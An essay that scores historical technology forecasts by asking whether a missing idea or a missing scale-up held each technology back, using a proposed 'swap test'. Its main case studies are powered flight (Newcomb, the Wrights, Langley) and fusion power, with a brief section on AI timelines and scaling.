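# Could past forecasters tell a missing insight from a missing scale-up?

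## What the question means and how an old forecast can be scored on it

Technology forecasters try to predict whether and when a machine or method that does not yet work will work. Most of their forecasts depend on a judgement about the obstacle. The builders may know what to do but lack the money, scale, data or engineering to do it, or they may need an idea that nobody has had yet. Historians can often tell afterwards which it was, but it is much less clear whether people could tell at the time.

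The intercontinental rocket is an example of a missing scale-up. In 1945 Germany's V-2 rocket weighed 14 tons and had a range of about 200 miles. The first atomic bombs weighed five tons, and simple arithmetic showed that a rocket able to carry one between continents would have to weigh about 200 tons. As the science writer Arthur C. Clarke tells it in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), American planners largely set long-range rockets aside for almost five years, while Soviet engineers built the 200-ton rocket. John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733, which greatly sped up weaving, is an example of a missing insight. Kay put a wooden box on each side of the loom to catch the shuttle, and a string to jerk it across. The historian Anton Howes, quoted by Capitalism Magazine in *Howes: Innovation is the Exception, Not The Rule*, points out that this took no new material and no science, and that people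 had been weaving for some five thousand years before anyone did it.

### Three kinds of obstacle

A *missing insight* is an idea, method or discovery that nobody has yet, and without which more of the known approach would not succeed. A *missing scale-up* means that the known approach would succeed with more money, size, data, computing power or ordinary engineering. An *outside ingredient* is a component that the field lacks and another field supplies, as engine makers supplied the petrol engine for aircraft.

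The outside ingredient needs its own name because the field is waiting for progress made elsewhere, rather than for more money or better ideas of its own. A forecaster therefore learns little from the field's spending or cleverness. Sometimes the wait is predictable. *Not even wrong*, by the technology analyst Benedict Evans, gives the examples of early handheld computers and the virtual reality headsets of the 1980s and 1990s. Chips were improving steadily, so one could say that these products would work some day, and the sensible plan was to do something else for twenty years. In other cases the ingredient arrives without warning, and nobody in the waiting field could have predicted when.

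*Epistemic standards for "Why did it take so long to invent X?"*, an essay on the history-of-technology site The Roots of Progress, proposes a demanding standard for showing that an invention was waiting for an outside ingredient, and applies it to the computer. People had a strong motive to build one, above all in wartime, and had made earlier attempts, some of them finished and well publicised. Those machines were measurably too slow, and a component from elsewhere, the vacuum tube, closed the gap. ENIAC, the electronic computer completed in 1945, multiplied over 2,000 times faster than the electromechanical Harvard Mark I. However, the vacuum tube amplifier dates from 1907, and the essay concedes that after that year a key insight may have been all that was missing, so the kind of obstacle holding back a technology can change over time.

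Jason Crawford (2022) notes in *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?* that an invention will not happen without a market, even if it is technically possible. Inventions that are absent for this reason do not show whether forecasters can recognise a missing idea.

Critics often claim that an insight is missing when they have shown only that one route to the goal is blocked. The essayist Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that a technology fails only if every approach to it fails. Physical limits stopped vacuum tubes from shrinking further, but computers kept shrinking because transistors replaced the tubes. To show that an insight is missing, a critic therefore has to rule out every approach known at the time, or rely on a law of physics that limits them all.

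### The diagnosis and the date

A forecaster makes a *diagnosis* by saying what kind of thing is missing, and a *dated forecast* by saying when the technology will work. Forecasters often do both in the same sentence, and they can be right about one and wrong about the other.

In an invented example, two engineers write in 1980 about a machine that picks strawberries. Anna says the known method will work once cameras and motors are good enough, and expects a working machine by 1990. Ben says the job needs a new method because nobody knows how to tell ripe fruit from leaves, and expects it to take until 2010. The machine arrives in 2010, using the 1980 method with better cameras and motors. A scorer who looked only at dates would call Ben the better forecaster, even though Anna was right about what was missing.

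Each old forecast should get two marks, one for the diagnosis and one for the date, scored independently. "Never" counts as a date. Some forecasts can be marked on only one. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run the American scientific war effort, told a Senate committee that nobody in the world knew how to send an atomic bomb 3,000 miles by rocket and land it on a chosen city, and that nobody would for a very long time. The first half is a clear diagnosis of missing insight, and Clarke thinks it was wrong. The second half is too vague to mark, because a Soviet rocket put the first satellite into orbit twelve years later and Bush never said how many years he meant by "a very long time".

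### The swap test

To mark a diagnosis, the scorer needs to know what was in fact missing. The *swap test* is a way to find out once the technology works:

1. Write down the old method and the old resources, from the time of the forecast, and the new method and the new resources, from the time when the technology worked.
2. Decide what level of performance counts as working.
3. Try the old method with the new resources.
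4. Try the new method with the old resources.

| Old method, new resources | New method, old resources | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| works | fails | a scale-up |
| fails | works | an insight |
| works | works | either would have been enough |
| fails | fails | both |

When the new resources include a component from another field, the top row needs one more check. If nobody could have bought that component at any price when the forecast was made, the obstacle was an outside ingredient.

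Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested old algorithms on new hardware and new algorithms on old hardware. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. They ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019, with 200 problems and a limit of 900 seconds per problem. The old solvers solved 71 to 93 problems on the new computer, and the new solvers solved 77 to 106 on the old one. The new solvers on the new computer solved 188 to 195. The paper concludes that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

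The same figures show that the verdict depends on the threshold set in step 2. The best old solver on the old machine solved 73 problems. If "working" means solving 80, the best solver passes in both swaps, so either kind of progress would have been enough. If it means solving 100, only a new solver on the old machine passes, which points to a missing insight. If it means solving 150, neither swap passes, so both were missing. A scorer therefore has to set the threshold before looking at the results and should base it on what the original forecasters were promising.

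One weakness of the test is that people have rarely run both halves of it. Even old software, which is only a file, can be hard to recover. Fichte and colleagues compared the search for twenty-year-old programs to "digging through a burnt library", and the source code of one important solver seems to be lost. For aircraft or reactors, somebody would have to pay to rebuild the old design with modern means. Usually one half is on record, and the historian has to infer the other from calculations, replicas or engineers' opinions.

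The second weakness is more serious, because scale often makes an idea findable. A new method may run on old resources even though nobody could have found it, or seen the point of it, without larger ones. It would then count as a missing insight under the test. For example, developers training a language model have to divide a growing computing budget between a larger model and more training text. A rule published in 2020 gave too little weight to text, partly because the experiments behind it used small models. Chinchilla scaling, a rule from 2022, corrected this. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, calculate that the newer rule has little advantage in the range where the first group had tested, and that the two rules diverge as the budget grows.

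How much an idea helps can depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues also compared the Transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one step at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extrapolating to 2017 budgets gave a gap of about 77 times. A swap test would therefore have shown a useful improvement on a small computer and something closer to a breakthrough on a large one, so every verdict from the test should include the scale at which it was run.

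### Clarke's two ways of being wrong

Clarke's book, the source of the rocket story, opens with confident experts who wrongly declared things impossible. Clarke sorts their errors into two kinds. In a *failure of nerve*, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see the conclusion they lead to. In a *failure of imagination*, the forecaster handles the available facts correctly, but the vital facts are still undiscovered and the forecaster does not admit that they might exist.

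Clarke's best-known example of a failure of nerve is Simon Newcomb, an American astronomer who argued that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could produce practical flight. Newcomb allowed that a wholly new discovery might change this, so he was diagnosing a missing insight. Clarke objects that the means of flight were already available. Clarke's next chapter uses the philosopher Auguste Comte and the physicist Ernest Rutherford as examples of failures of imagination. Comte wrote in 1835 that we could never learn the chemical make-up of the stars, and the spectroscope proved him wrong. Rutherford, who did most to reveal the structure of the atom, mocked the idea of harnessing its energy. The discovery of uranium fission proved him wrong, and the first chain reaction followed five years after his death.

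The two failures score differently. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster makes a wrong diagnosis, saying that a discovery is missing when the known means would do. A failure of imagination is closer to a right diagnosis with a wrong date. Comte and Rutherford were correct that nothing then known would work, but they wrongly concluded that nothing ever would.

Clarke's scheme has no name for the optimist who asks for more money when an idea is missing. Clarke, who had himself taken part in the dispute over space flight, also left out the pessimists who were right. Because his list includes only sceptics who were refuted, it cannot show how often sceptics are wrong. Evans describes a case where the pessimists were right, the Bell Rocket Belt, which flew for 21 seconds because it burned almost a litre of fuel per second. A half-hour flight would have required the pilot to carry nearly two tonnes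 of fuel. Engineers knew this in 1962, and the people who called the belt a toy were correct.

### Hindsight, and plans that nobody paid for

Anyone who scores an old forecast already knows the outcome. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an outcome as more likely or more foreseeable after learning of it. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports an experiment in which people gave the actual outcome a probability of about 61% on average when they judged in hindsight, and about 50% when instructed to judge in foresight. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* describes three components that can occur separately: people misremember their own earlier forecasts, feel that the outcome was inevitable, and feel that they could have foreseen it.

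Each of these can spoil a score. Memoirs and later interviews are poor evidence of what someone predicted, so the scorer should use words written before the outcome. The sense of foreseeability does the most harm, because a missing idea looks obvious once someone has had it. Weavers worked for five thousand years without inventing the flying shuttle, for example. It also helps to read the forecaster's reasons, since a correct diagnosis made on bad grounds may be luck. It is uncertain how far a scorer can set the outcome aside. *Self-related motivational aspects of hindsight bias in soccer athletes* describes a school of thought that holds the bias is automatic and so survives warnings. In the first experiment, however, people's hindsight judgements averaged 59%, and the average fell to 49% when they then had to judge in foresight.

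A forecast that depends on funding, such as "Give us this budget and we will have a working machine in ten years," predicts only what will happen if the budget arrives. If it never does, the claim is untested and both marks should stay blank. Counting it as a failed prediction would be unfair to the forecaster, and counting it as a good plan that governments ignored would give credit for something that never happened. Plans for fusion power are the main example.

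Very occasionally, someone later funds a project that was turned down. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculators, offered the British government the plans for Difference Engine No. 2 in 1852 and got no encouragement. Histories of computing routinely blamed Babbage's failures on the limits of Victorian engineering, in effect a missing outside ingredient. In 1985 the Science Museum in London set out to build the machine, a project that its leader, Doron Swade, recounts in *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer* (1993). The team used modern tools but held the parts to a precision that Babbage's own engineer could have reached, about two thousandths of an inch. They had to correct mistakes in the drawings, including a carrying mechanism that could not have worked as drawn. The engine completed its first full calculation in November 1991.

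The Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* concludes that politics, economics and personalities had as much to do with Babbage's failure as technology did. That settles the matter for one of his machines, but not for his more ambitious Analytical Engine, a programmable computer that nobody has built. Clarke believed the Analytical Engine had to wait for better machine tools, and that diagnosis has not yet been scored.

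### Why forecasts of transformative AI depend on the diagnosis

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasts of when it will arrive depend heavily on what the forecaster thinks is missing. If scale is missing, the forecaster can estimate how much computing power and data the known methods would need and project when somebody will be able to afford that much, which gives a date with wide margins of error. If an insight is missing, the same projection gives only the date of a very large computer, which helps predict transformative AI only so far as large computers help people find ideas. If an outside ingredient is missing, such as a new kind of chip, the forecaster has to follow a different industry. Two people can agree on every trend in chips and spending and still be decades apart on transformative AI, because only one of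 them expects those trends to be enough to produce it.

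## Arguments from physics and tests with gliders: powered flight

In September 1901, twenty-seven months before the first powered flight, two Americans disagreed about what the aeroplane lacked. Simon Newcomb, the astronomer whom Clarke accused of a failure of nerve, argued from physics that a man-carrying machine needed a new discovery. Wilbur Wright, a bicycle maker who had spent two seasons testing gliders with his brother Orville, told a meeting of engineers that people already knew how to build the wings and the engine, and lacked only a way to balance the machine in flight.

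### Newcomb's case for a missing discovery

In *Is the Airship Coming?*, Newcomb reasoned that a flying machine must either float like a balloon or hold itself up on wings. He thought inventors might manage a steerable balloon, but that it would never carry ordinary traffic because it would need a thousand times the bulk of a train with the same load.

Newcomb compared two winged machines of the same shape, one twice the size of the other in every dimension. The larger has eight times the volume and so eight times the weight, but only four times the wing area. Its engine gives more than four times the power but less than eight. The builder can make up the difference only by thinning the parts, which weakens them. Newcomb concluded that the smallest machine would fly first, and that it would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker" and carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought a machine for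 even one man would need "some new metal or some new force".

The figures for weight and area are correct, but Newcomb left out speed. A larger machine can make up for its smaller share of wing by flying faster:

1. Multiply every length by *k*. The weight grows by *k*³ and the wing area by *k*².
2. Lift is proportional to wing area times the square of the speed, and it has to equal the weight. The square of the speed therefore grows by *k*³ ÷ *k*² = *k*, and the speed by √*k*.
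3. Power is air resistance times speed. For machines of the same shape, resistance is a fixed fraction of weight, so the power needed per pound also grows by √*k*.

A machine of double the size has to fly 1.41 times as fast and needs 1.41 times as much power per pound. Calculating how large a machine can be from this penalty also requires a measurement.

Wilbur Wright (1901) reported in *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, the text of his Chicago lecture, that the brothers' 1901 glider and its operator together weighed 240 pounds and met 40 pounds of resistance at 24 miles an hour. Overcoming that resistance takes about 2.6 horsepower. The brothers' first propellers later turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, so the engine would have to give about 4 horsepower, or one for every 60 pounds of total weight. An engine weighing 60 pounds per horsepower would therefore leave no weight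 for wings or pilot, while one weighing 15 pounds per horsepower would take up a quarter of the total. If a builder doubled the glider in every dimension, its weight would rise to nearly a ton, each horsepower could carry only about 43 pounds, and the lighter engine would take up about a third of the total. Newcomb's law therefore did limit the size of aeroplanes, but with engines of 15 pounds per horsepower the limit was far above the size of an insect.

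Newcomb also described the metal that would change his mind. A sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton, or about 2.5 kilograms per square metre. The Wrights' glider had 308 square feet of wing and weighed about 100 pounds, or 1.6 kilograms per square metre for the entire machine. It was made of wood, cloth and wire, and it had carried a man that summer. The same construction would have weighed more per square metre at Newcomb's size, but the glider needed only 29 square metres of wing to carry its operator. Newcomb was imagining a wing that got its stiffness from its material. Octave Chanute, a Chicago engineer who also built gliders, had stiffened two light surfaces by bracing them together like a bridge truss, and the Wrights copied the arrangement.

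Newcomb also objected on safety grounds that a steamship with a broken engine floats, whereas a flying machine would drop, with fatal results. William Beaty (1999), in *Re: Newcomb's paper*, reproduces an article of 22 October 1903 in which Newcomb repeated that an aeroplane that stops "falls a dead mass". By then the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had made some two thousand glides without an engine, starting from hilltops and landing on foot. Newcomb mentioned neither Lilienthal nor any other experimenter in the 1901 article. He ended that article by arguing that people had wanted to fly for as long as mathematicians had wanted to square the circle, and that past wonders are no evidence about a wonder "long sought and never found". This is a fair warning against general optimism, but it ignores any recent progress on the problem.

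### How light the engines had become

Chanute, the president of the engineers' society, introduced Wright's lecture with figures on engines. He said that engineers who looked into flight had soon decided that the great obstacle was the lack of a light enough motor. Fifteen years earlier, the lightest steam motor, the marine engine, had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, and gas engines had weighed much more. By 1901, some steam motors weighed 10 pounds per horsepower and some gas engines weighed 12½ to 15.

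Some builders had reached such figures earlier. Hiram Maxim built a steam-driven flying machine in England in the early 1890s. His *Natural and Artificial Flight* gives the weight of the engine and boiler as 6 pounds per horsepower, and that of the complete power plant, with pumps, condenser and water, as under 11 pounds per horsepower.

The 1903 Wright Flyer had 12 horsepower and weighed 750 to 800 pounds with its pilot. The last column of the table shows what a 12-horsepower engine would have weighed at each ratio.

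| Engine | Pounds per horsepower | Weight at 12 horsepower |
|---|---|---|
| Marine steam engine, about 1886 | 60 | 720 pounds |
| Maxim's complete steam plant, 1894 | under 11 | under 132 pounds |
| Best steam motors, 1901 | 10 | 120 pounds |
| Gas engines, 1901 | 12½ to 15 | 150 to 180 pounds |
| The Wrights' petrol engine, 1903 (their estimate) | up to 17 | up to 200 pounds |

A marine engine of 1886 would have weighed nearly as much as the whole Flyer with its pilot, but any of the other engines in the table would have been light enough. Maxim's engines gave 360 horsepower, and he thought large engines weighed less per horsepower than very small ones, so a small copy might have been heavier than the table suggests. However, by 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had built a steam plant of just over one horsepower that weighed less than 7 pounds without its water.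 Engines good enough for flight existed by the mid-1890s, and nobody had needed a new metal or a new force to build them.

Petrol engines were also easy to come by. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, a collection of their own accounts, the Wright brothers describe writing to car and motor builders for an 8-horsepower engine weighing at most 200 pounds. One company offered a 135-pound engine, but the brothers doubted its power rating. They built their own in their bicycle workshop and had it running on the test block six weeks after starting the design.

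### Agreement on balance, disagreement about the remedy

Experimenters had already seen what happened once a machine had a powerful enough engine. On 31 July 1894 Maxim ran his steam machine, which weighed more than three tons and carried three people, along a track at Baldwyn's Park in Kent. The Bodleian Libraries' *The Flying Machine of Hiram Maxim* reports that it left the rails and flew for eight seconds before crashing. Monash University's *Sir Hiram Maxim* gives the distance as about 200 feet and the lift as about 10,000 pounds. In his lecture, Wright cited an 8,000-pound machine, evidently Maxim's, as proof that adequate wings and power were already available. One printing of the lecture dates the trial to 1884, which must be a misprint, since Wright then says that nearly eight years had passed.

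Maxim also concluded that a machine could now lift itself and its crew, and that the next question was how to steer and control it once it was free of the ground. Langley, whose unmanned steam models flew over the Potomac in 1896, took a similar view. He wrote in 1897 that the power to fly came early, "but it is not all", and that balancing was the "all-important difficulty" (Langley 1902, *The Langley Aerodrome*, a reprint). Chanute told the engineers that the problem of safety, or stability, should be solved before anyone fitted a motor. The clearest evidence came from Lilienthal, who steered by shifting his body weight under the wings, glided more than 1,000 feet on a few occasions, and died in a fall in 1896. Wright credited him with being the first to see that balancing was the first of the great problems rather than the last.

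These men agreed about what was missing but not about the remedy. Most wanted a machine that balanced itself. Maxim set the outer wings at an upward angle so that the machine would roll back to level, and planned to have a gyroscope work the rudders. Langley arranged the parts of his craft so that it would return to its position when disturbed. Chanute built gliders with a spring-mounted tail and wing tips that folded back in a gust.

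Wright and Wright explain that they rejected this approach because upward-angled wings kept a machine rocking from side to side, and the forces that restored its balance in calm air upset it in wind. They decided to build a machine with no tendency to right itself and have the pilot balance it. Shifting the pilot's weight would not work for large machines, because a pilot can move only so far, while the force of a gust grows with the size of the wings. Twisting the wings, so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other, would use the wind's own force, which grows at the same rate. Invention & Technology's *The Wright Brothers How They Flew* suggests that the bicycle business helped. A bicycle leans into a turn, so banking seemed natural to the brothers, while other experimenters pictured an aeroplane turning flat, like a car.

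The Wrights' choice could be tested with a glider, so it needed no material or engine that builders lacked in 1880. It was a missing insight in the strict sense, and even people who had correctly identified the problem missed it.

### What the gliders showed about Wright's own verdict

In his lecture, Wright divided the difficulties of flight into wings, power and balance. He considered the first two "to a certain extent solved". He said the age of flying machines would arrive once balance was worked out, because "all other difficulties are of minor importance".

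The same lecture contains the evidence against this. The brothers had used Lilienthal's published tables of air pressure to size the 1901 glider so that a 17-mile-an-hour wind would hold it up at an angle of three degrees with a man aboard, a total weight of 240 pounds. That wind would not hold up even the glider's own 100 pounds. The lift was about a third of the calculated amount.

Wright suspected several errors in the lift calculation. The wind gauge read nearly 15% high, and this error was squared because lift depends on the square of the speed. The standard constant for turning wind speed into pressure was at least 20% too large, and Lilienthal's figure for lift at three degrees was nearly 50% too large. Together, these errors would reduce the expected lift to about 42% of the calculated value. Wright thought that stacking one wing above the other accounted for some of the remaining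 shortfall.

The Wright brothers began with complete faith in the existing data but discarded it after two years. In Dayton they built two testing machines and measured nearly 50 wing shapes at angles from zero to 45 degrees. Marine engineers had only rules of thumb for ships' screws, so the brothers also spent months working out a theory of propellers. The propellers they built from it were about a third more efficient than Maxim's or Langley's.

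Balance also required more than twisting the wings. In free flight, the wing set at the steeper angle dropped when it should have risen, because its extra resistance slowed it down. A fixed vertical fin at the back made the machine dangerous. The brothers solved the problem with a movable rudder that worked together with the twisting of the wings. With it they made nearly 1,000 glides in September and October 1902, some against a 36-mile-an-hour wind.

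On 17 December 1903 the powered machine made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds and covering 852 feet. In 1904 and 1905 it still sometimes rolled over sideways in a turn whatever the pilot did, and the brothers did not fully fix this until the end of September 1905. By their own account, control took them longer than anything else. Wright correctly identified the main obstacle but wrongly called the others minor. Only full-size tests showed that they were not, because people using the published tables could not see the error.

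### Langley enlarges a working model

Langley took the approach that would make sense if only scale-up were missing. His 1896 models weighed about 30 pounds, had wingspans of 12 to 13 feet, and flew half a mile or more. They already contradicted Newcomb's forecast that the first flyer would be able to lift only an insect. Langley declared that mechanical flight had been proved practicable and left its "commercial and practical development" to others, but then accepted government money to build a machine for a pilot.

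Abbot (1942), in *The 1914 Tests of the Langley "Aerodrome"*, gives the measurements of Langley's machine. Each wing was 22½ feet long, so the machine was at least 3.6 times as wide as the models. By Newcomb's rule, an exact enlargement of the models would have weighed about 1,400 pounds, but Langley's machine weighed 850 pounds with its pilot. It had to be built far more lightly than the models, which was the trade between weight and strength that Newcomb had warned against. Langley had met this problem with the models, and spent nearly a year stiffening their wings after air pressure bent them out of shape.

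The aircraft had a superb engine but crude controls. The engine gave 52 horsepower, so the whole aircraft, including the pilot, weighed about 16 pounds per horsepower, slightly less than the Wrights' estimate for their engine alone. The machine relied on the upward angle of its wings for sideways balance and mainly on a fixed tail for fore-and-aft balance. The pilot could make only a few slight adjustments.

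Langley's crew launched his Aerodrome by catapult from the roof of a houseboat on 7 October and 8 December 1903, and it fell into the Potomac both times. Witnesses saw a brace catch on the launching gear, and Langley insisted that only the launch was at fault. In 2004 Lorenzo Auriti and James DeLaurier of the University of Toronto tested models of the wings in a wind tunnel and found that the loads at launch exceeded what the structure could bear.

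The press took the first crash as evidence against flight in general. *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years* (Funnell, 2025) quotes an editorial of 9 October 1903 that put a real flying machine one million to ten million years away. Like Newcomb, its writer blamed the relation between weight and strength in materials. But the crash was evidence about one design, and the Wrights were assembling a different one in North Carolina that week.

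### The 1914 trials as a swap test

In 1914 the Smithsonian hired the aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss to test again whether Langley's machine could fly. This looks like a swap test, in which an old method is tried with newer resources. Curtiss had just lost a patent case to the Wrights and stood to gain if an earlier machine had been capable of flight. Smithsonian officials then repeatedly stated that the trials had proved Langley's 1903 machine capable of sustained flight with a man aboard.

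The trials could not show this, because Curtiss changed the method along with the resources. Abbot, who by 1942 was head of the Smithsonian and wanted to end a long quarrel with Orville Wright, published Wright's list of 35 differences and accepted it as correct. The rebuilt machine had:

- flatter wings, with stronger ribs and spars and a different system of bracing
- propellers reshaped after early Wright blades
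- an elevator and a movable rudder, which gave the pilot a method of sideways balance that Curtiss's own expert witness called identical in principle to the Wrights'.

Even so, the Aerodrome's longest hop with Langley's engine lasted about five seconds. The Smithsonian's observer blamed the weight of the floats, which Curtiss had added to take off from a lake. The machine now weighed 1,170 pounds, and its old engine produced only about 35 horsepower. Curtiss's team then fitted a modern propeller and an 80-horsepower engine, and the machine flew. Linda Hall Library's *Flying Machines* records a flight on 17 September 1914.

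A later trial, in June 1915, came closer to a fair test. The team took out the added frame that braced the rear wings and put back a single post like Langley's. The rear wings folded up during the attempted take-off, as they had in December 1903. The original structure was probably too weak to fly, whatever the engine.

The events of 1903 make a better swap test than the trials of 1914. Langley, whose method relied on automatic balance, failed despite having government money and about four times as much power per pound of aircraft as the Wrights. The Wrights succeeded with a better method, a weak engine and their own savings. If the test starts from the resources of the mid-1890s, the missing item counts as an insight, because the old method failed even with better resources, and the table of engine weights implies that the new method would have worked with those available at the time. If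 the test starts from the engines of 1886, both an insight and an outside ingredient were missing, because a 12-horsepower engine would have weighed 720 pounds and the new method would have failed too.

### Did the engine or the idea set the date?

*Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (Kokotajlo, 2021), an essay that uses flight as a precedent for AI, argues that engines determined when the aeroplane arrived. Kokotajlo guessed that aeroplanes would have arrived soon after engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight, and then had an assistant collect data on historical engines. The first flight came at about the time engines reached that ratio. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane but not the decade, because without the Wrights, engines would have kept improving until a much cruder design could fly.

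There is good evidence on this side. Chanute's remarks show that engineers at the time already saw engine weight as the obstacle, so it was not picked out in hindsight. Lighter engines may also have drawn people to the problem of control. The Wrights describe 1885 to 1900 as a period of unprecedented activity in aeronautics, and engines improved most in those same years. Maxim (1910), who was less detached, made a similar claim in *The New Maxim Aeroplane*, writing that recent aeroplanes differed little from his Baldwyn's Park machine except in size and motive power.

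Kokotajlo's data are too thin to support the conclusion well. According to the appendix, the assistant could not find figures for many engines, and many of the steam figures cover a whole locomotive, which makes those engines look worse than they were. The match with bird muscle also rests on one event coinciding with one threshold. An aeroplane needs enough power for its own weight and air resistance, not a bird's ratio of power to weight, and engines had enough by the mid-1890s. Maxim and Langley both had engines with more power for their weight than the Wrights', but neither achieved controlled flight with a person aboard.

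Engines set the earliest possible date for powered flight, and the missing idea delayed it by roughly eight or nine years. Kokotajlo's claim about the decade holds because the delay fits within a decade. But the claim fails as an account of what was missing in 1901. A wealthy backer who followed it would have paid for better engines, which were already Maxim and Langley's strength. Kokotajlo replies that flight control "turned out to be insufficiently difficult" to matter much for the timing. In support of this, two men solved it in about six years with their own money. But most of the others had died or given up by the time those two began their trials, so without them the delay could have been much longer, though this can't be tested.

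### Marks for the forecasters

| Forecaster | Diagnosis | Mark | Date | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, 1901 | A new metal or force is missing | Wrong | Not before that discovery | Wrong |
| Chanute, 1901 | Engines will do; stability is missing | Right | "Eventually" | Blank |
| Maxim, after 1894 | Control is missing, with money and a larger field | Partly right | None | Blank |
| Langley, 1897 | The principle is proved; development remains | Wrong | "Soon" | Blank |
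| Wilbur Wright, 1901 | Balance is missing; the rest is minor | Mostly right | Fifty years | Wrong |

Langley is marked wrong because, although he named balance as the great difficulty, the 1897 account treated it as solved. Maxim gets only partial credit because he expected a gyroscope and a bigger budget to be enough. Newcomb later made the claim stronger. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* (1911) quotes a requirement for a substance a hundred times as strong as steel and some unsuspected force, and contrasts it with a flight from St. Louis to New York in a machine that used neither.

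The people who had tested machines in the air, or tried to, diagnosed the problem much better than Newcomb, who had only calculated. They were no better at predicting dates, and mostly declined to give any. Someone who plotted Chanute's engine weights in 1901 and allowed a few more years for the details would have predicted the timing better than all of them, without knowing what the details were.

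Wilbur Wright's date is the least secure in the table because it comes from a later confession. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* reproduces his statement that in 1901 he told Orville that man would not fly for fifty years. Hindsight usually pulls such memories towards what happened, but the forecast he remembered was off by forty-eight years. It also fits the brothers' description of the 1901 experiments as "far from encouraging".

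## Costed plans and a measured threshold: fusion power

Fusion researchers have had an agreed threshold to reach since the 1950s, unlike aeroplane builders in 1901, who could follow the falling weight of engines but had no agreed figure at which a machine would fly. Fusion, the process that powers the sun, releases energy when light atomic nuclei collide hard enough to merge. The US government began paying for research on controlled fusion in 1951. By 1976 its planners had a target figure, a series of machines getting closer to it and a cost estimate for each remaining step. They thought they mainly lacked scale, and their dates depended on money that the government never provided.

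### The figure a fusion plasma has to reach

The easiest fuel to use is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. At fusion temperatures it becomes a *plasma*, a gas whose electrons have separated from its nuclei. Each reaction makes a helium nucleus, which carries a fifth of the energy, and a neutron, which carries the rest. A magnetic field can keep the helium nucleus in the plasma, where it heats the remaining fuel, but the neutron escapes.

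In 1955 J. D. Lawson worked out what a plasma has to do to repay the energy spent on heating it. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, explain the calculation in its modern form, which also counts the heat that leaks out of the plasma:

1. A cubic metre of plasma containing *n* nuclei, half of each fuel, gives out fusion power of ¼*n*²*RE*. *E* is the energy of one reaction, and *R* is a reaction rate that depends on the temperature *T*.
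2. A fifth of this power stays in the plasma as heat. Outside heaters supply a further amount, equal to the fusion power divided by *Q*, the *gain*. The total heating is ¼*n*²*RE*(0.2 + 1/*Q*).
3. The plasma radiates power of *Cn*²√*T*, where *C* is a constant.
4. The plasma holds heat of 3*nT* and loses it over a time τ, the *energy confinement time*, so the leak is 3*nT*/τ.
5. In a steady state the heating equals the losses, which gives *n*τ = 3*T* ÷ [¼*RE*(0.2 + 1/*Q*) − *C*√*T*].

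The right-hand side contains only the temperature and the gain, so at any given temperature each level of gain requires a fixed value of density times confinement time, *n*τ. The *Lawson criterion* is the combination of temperature and *n*τ at which the plasma keeps itself hot with no outside heating, a state called *ignition*. Multiplying *n*τ by the temperature gives the *triple product*, a single number that researchers can plot year by year.

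Lawson also found a minimum temperature. The plasma's self-heating and its radiation both grow with *n*², so their ratio doesn't depend on density. Below 4.3 thousand electronvolts (keV), or about 50 million degrees, the plasma loses more energy to radiation than it gains from self-heating.

For a magnetically held plasma at about 20 keV, *breakeven*, a gain of 1, requires a triple product of roughly 10²¹ keV·s/m³. With 10²⁰ nuclei in each cubic metre, the plasma must hold its heat for half a second. Wurzel and Hsu think a practical magnetic power station needs a gain of 20 or more. If radiation is ignored, the formula above gives a triple product nearly five times that of breakeven for a gain of 20, and six times for ignition.

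Researchers know the triple product at which a plasma should work and can plot their progress towards it. But the measure can mislead, because higher density or longer confinement cannot make up for too low a temperature. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, give the example of an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories that exceeded 10²¹ at only 2.6 keV, which is too cold for breakeven.

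A more serious limit for a forecaster is that Lawson did not consider how to hold the plasma in place. His criterion gives the confinement time a machine needs, but it does not show whether a bigger machine would achieve it or whether somebody must first think of a better design.

### Ten years to a reactor

*Fusion* (1979), a General Accounting Office audit for Congress, reports that researchers in the 1950s thought it would be relatively simple to achieve the right density, temperature and confinement. Some predicted a demonstration reactor within ten years. Three American laboratories each tried a different magnetic container. Livermore's magnetic mirror was a tube with strong fields at the ends to turn particles back. The Z-pinch at Los Alamos squeezed a ring of plasma with an internal field, and Princeton's stellarator held a ring with two external fields.

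Researchers reached a high enough density in 1953 and a high enough temperature in 1962, but not together, and never with enough confinement time, because the plasma kept escaping. From 1959 to about 1968 interest waned and pessimism took over.

In 1969 the Soviet Union announced an unusually long confinement time in a *tokamak*, a doughnut-shaped vessel in which a current through the plasma supplies part of the magnetic field. American researchers quickly converted their stellarator programme to tokamaks, and further measurements confirmed the Soviet results. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, credits the increasingly large tokamaks of the next two decades with improving confinement by a factor of several million.

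This looks like a missing insight. American researchers could adopt the new method at once in their existing laboratories, which is half of a swap test. But Dean also notes that physicists had sketched many, if not most, of the basic approaches to fusion in the 1950s. They had not yet discovered which arrangement held a plasma well. The other half of the test is less clear, because nobody gave the older devices tokamak-sized budgets. In 1979 Soviet researchers still thought the stellarator might make a simpler and cheaper reactor.

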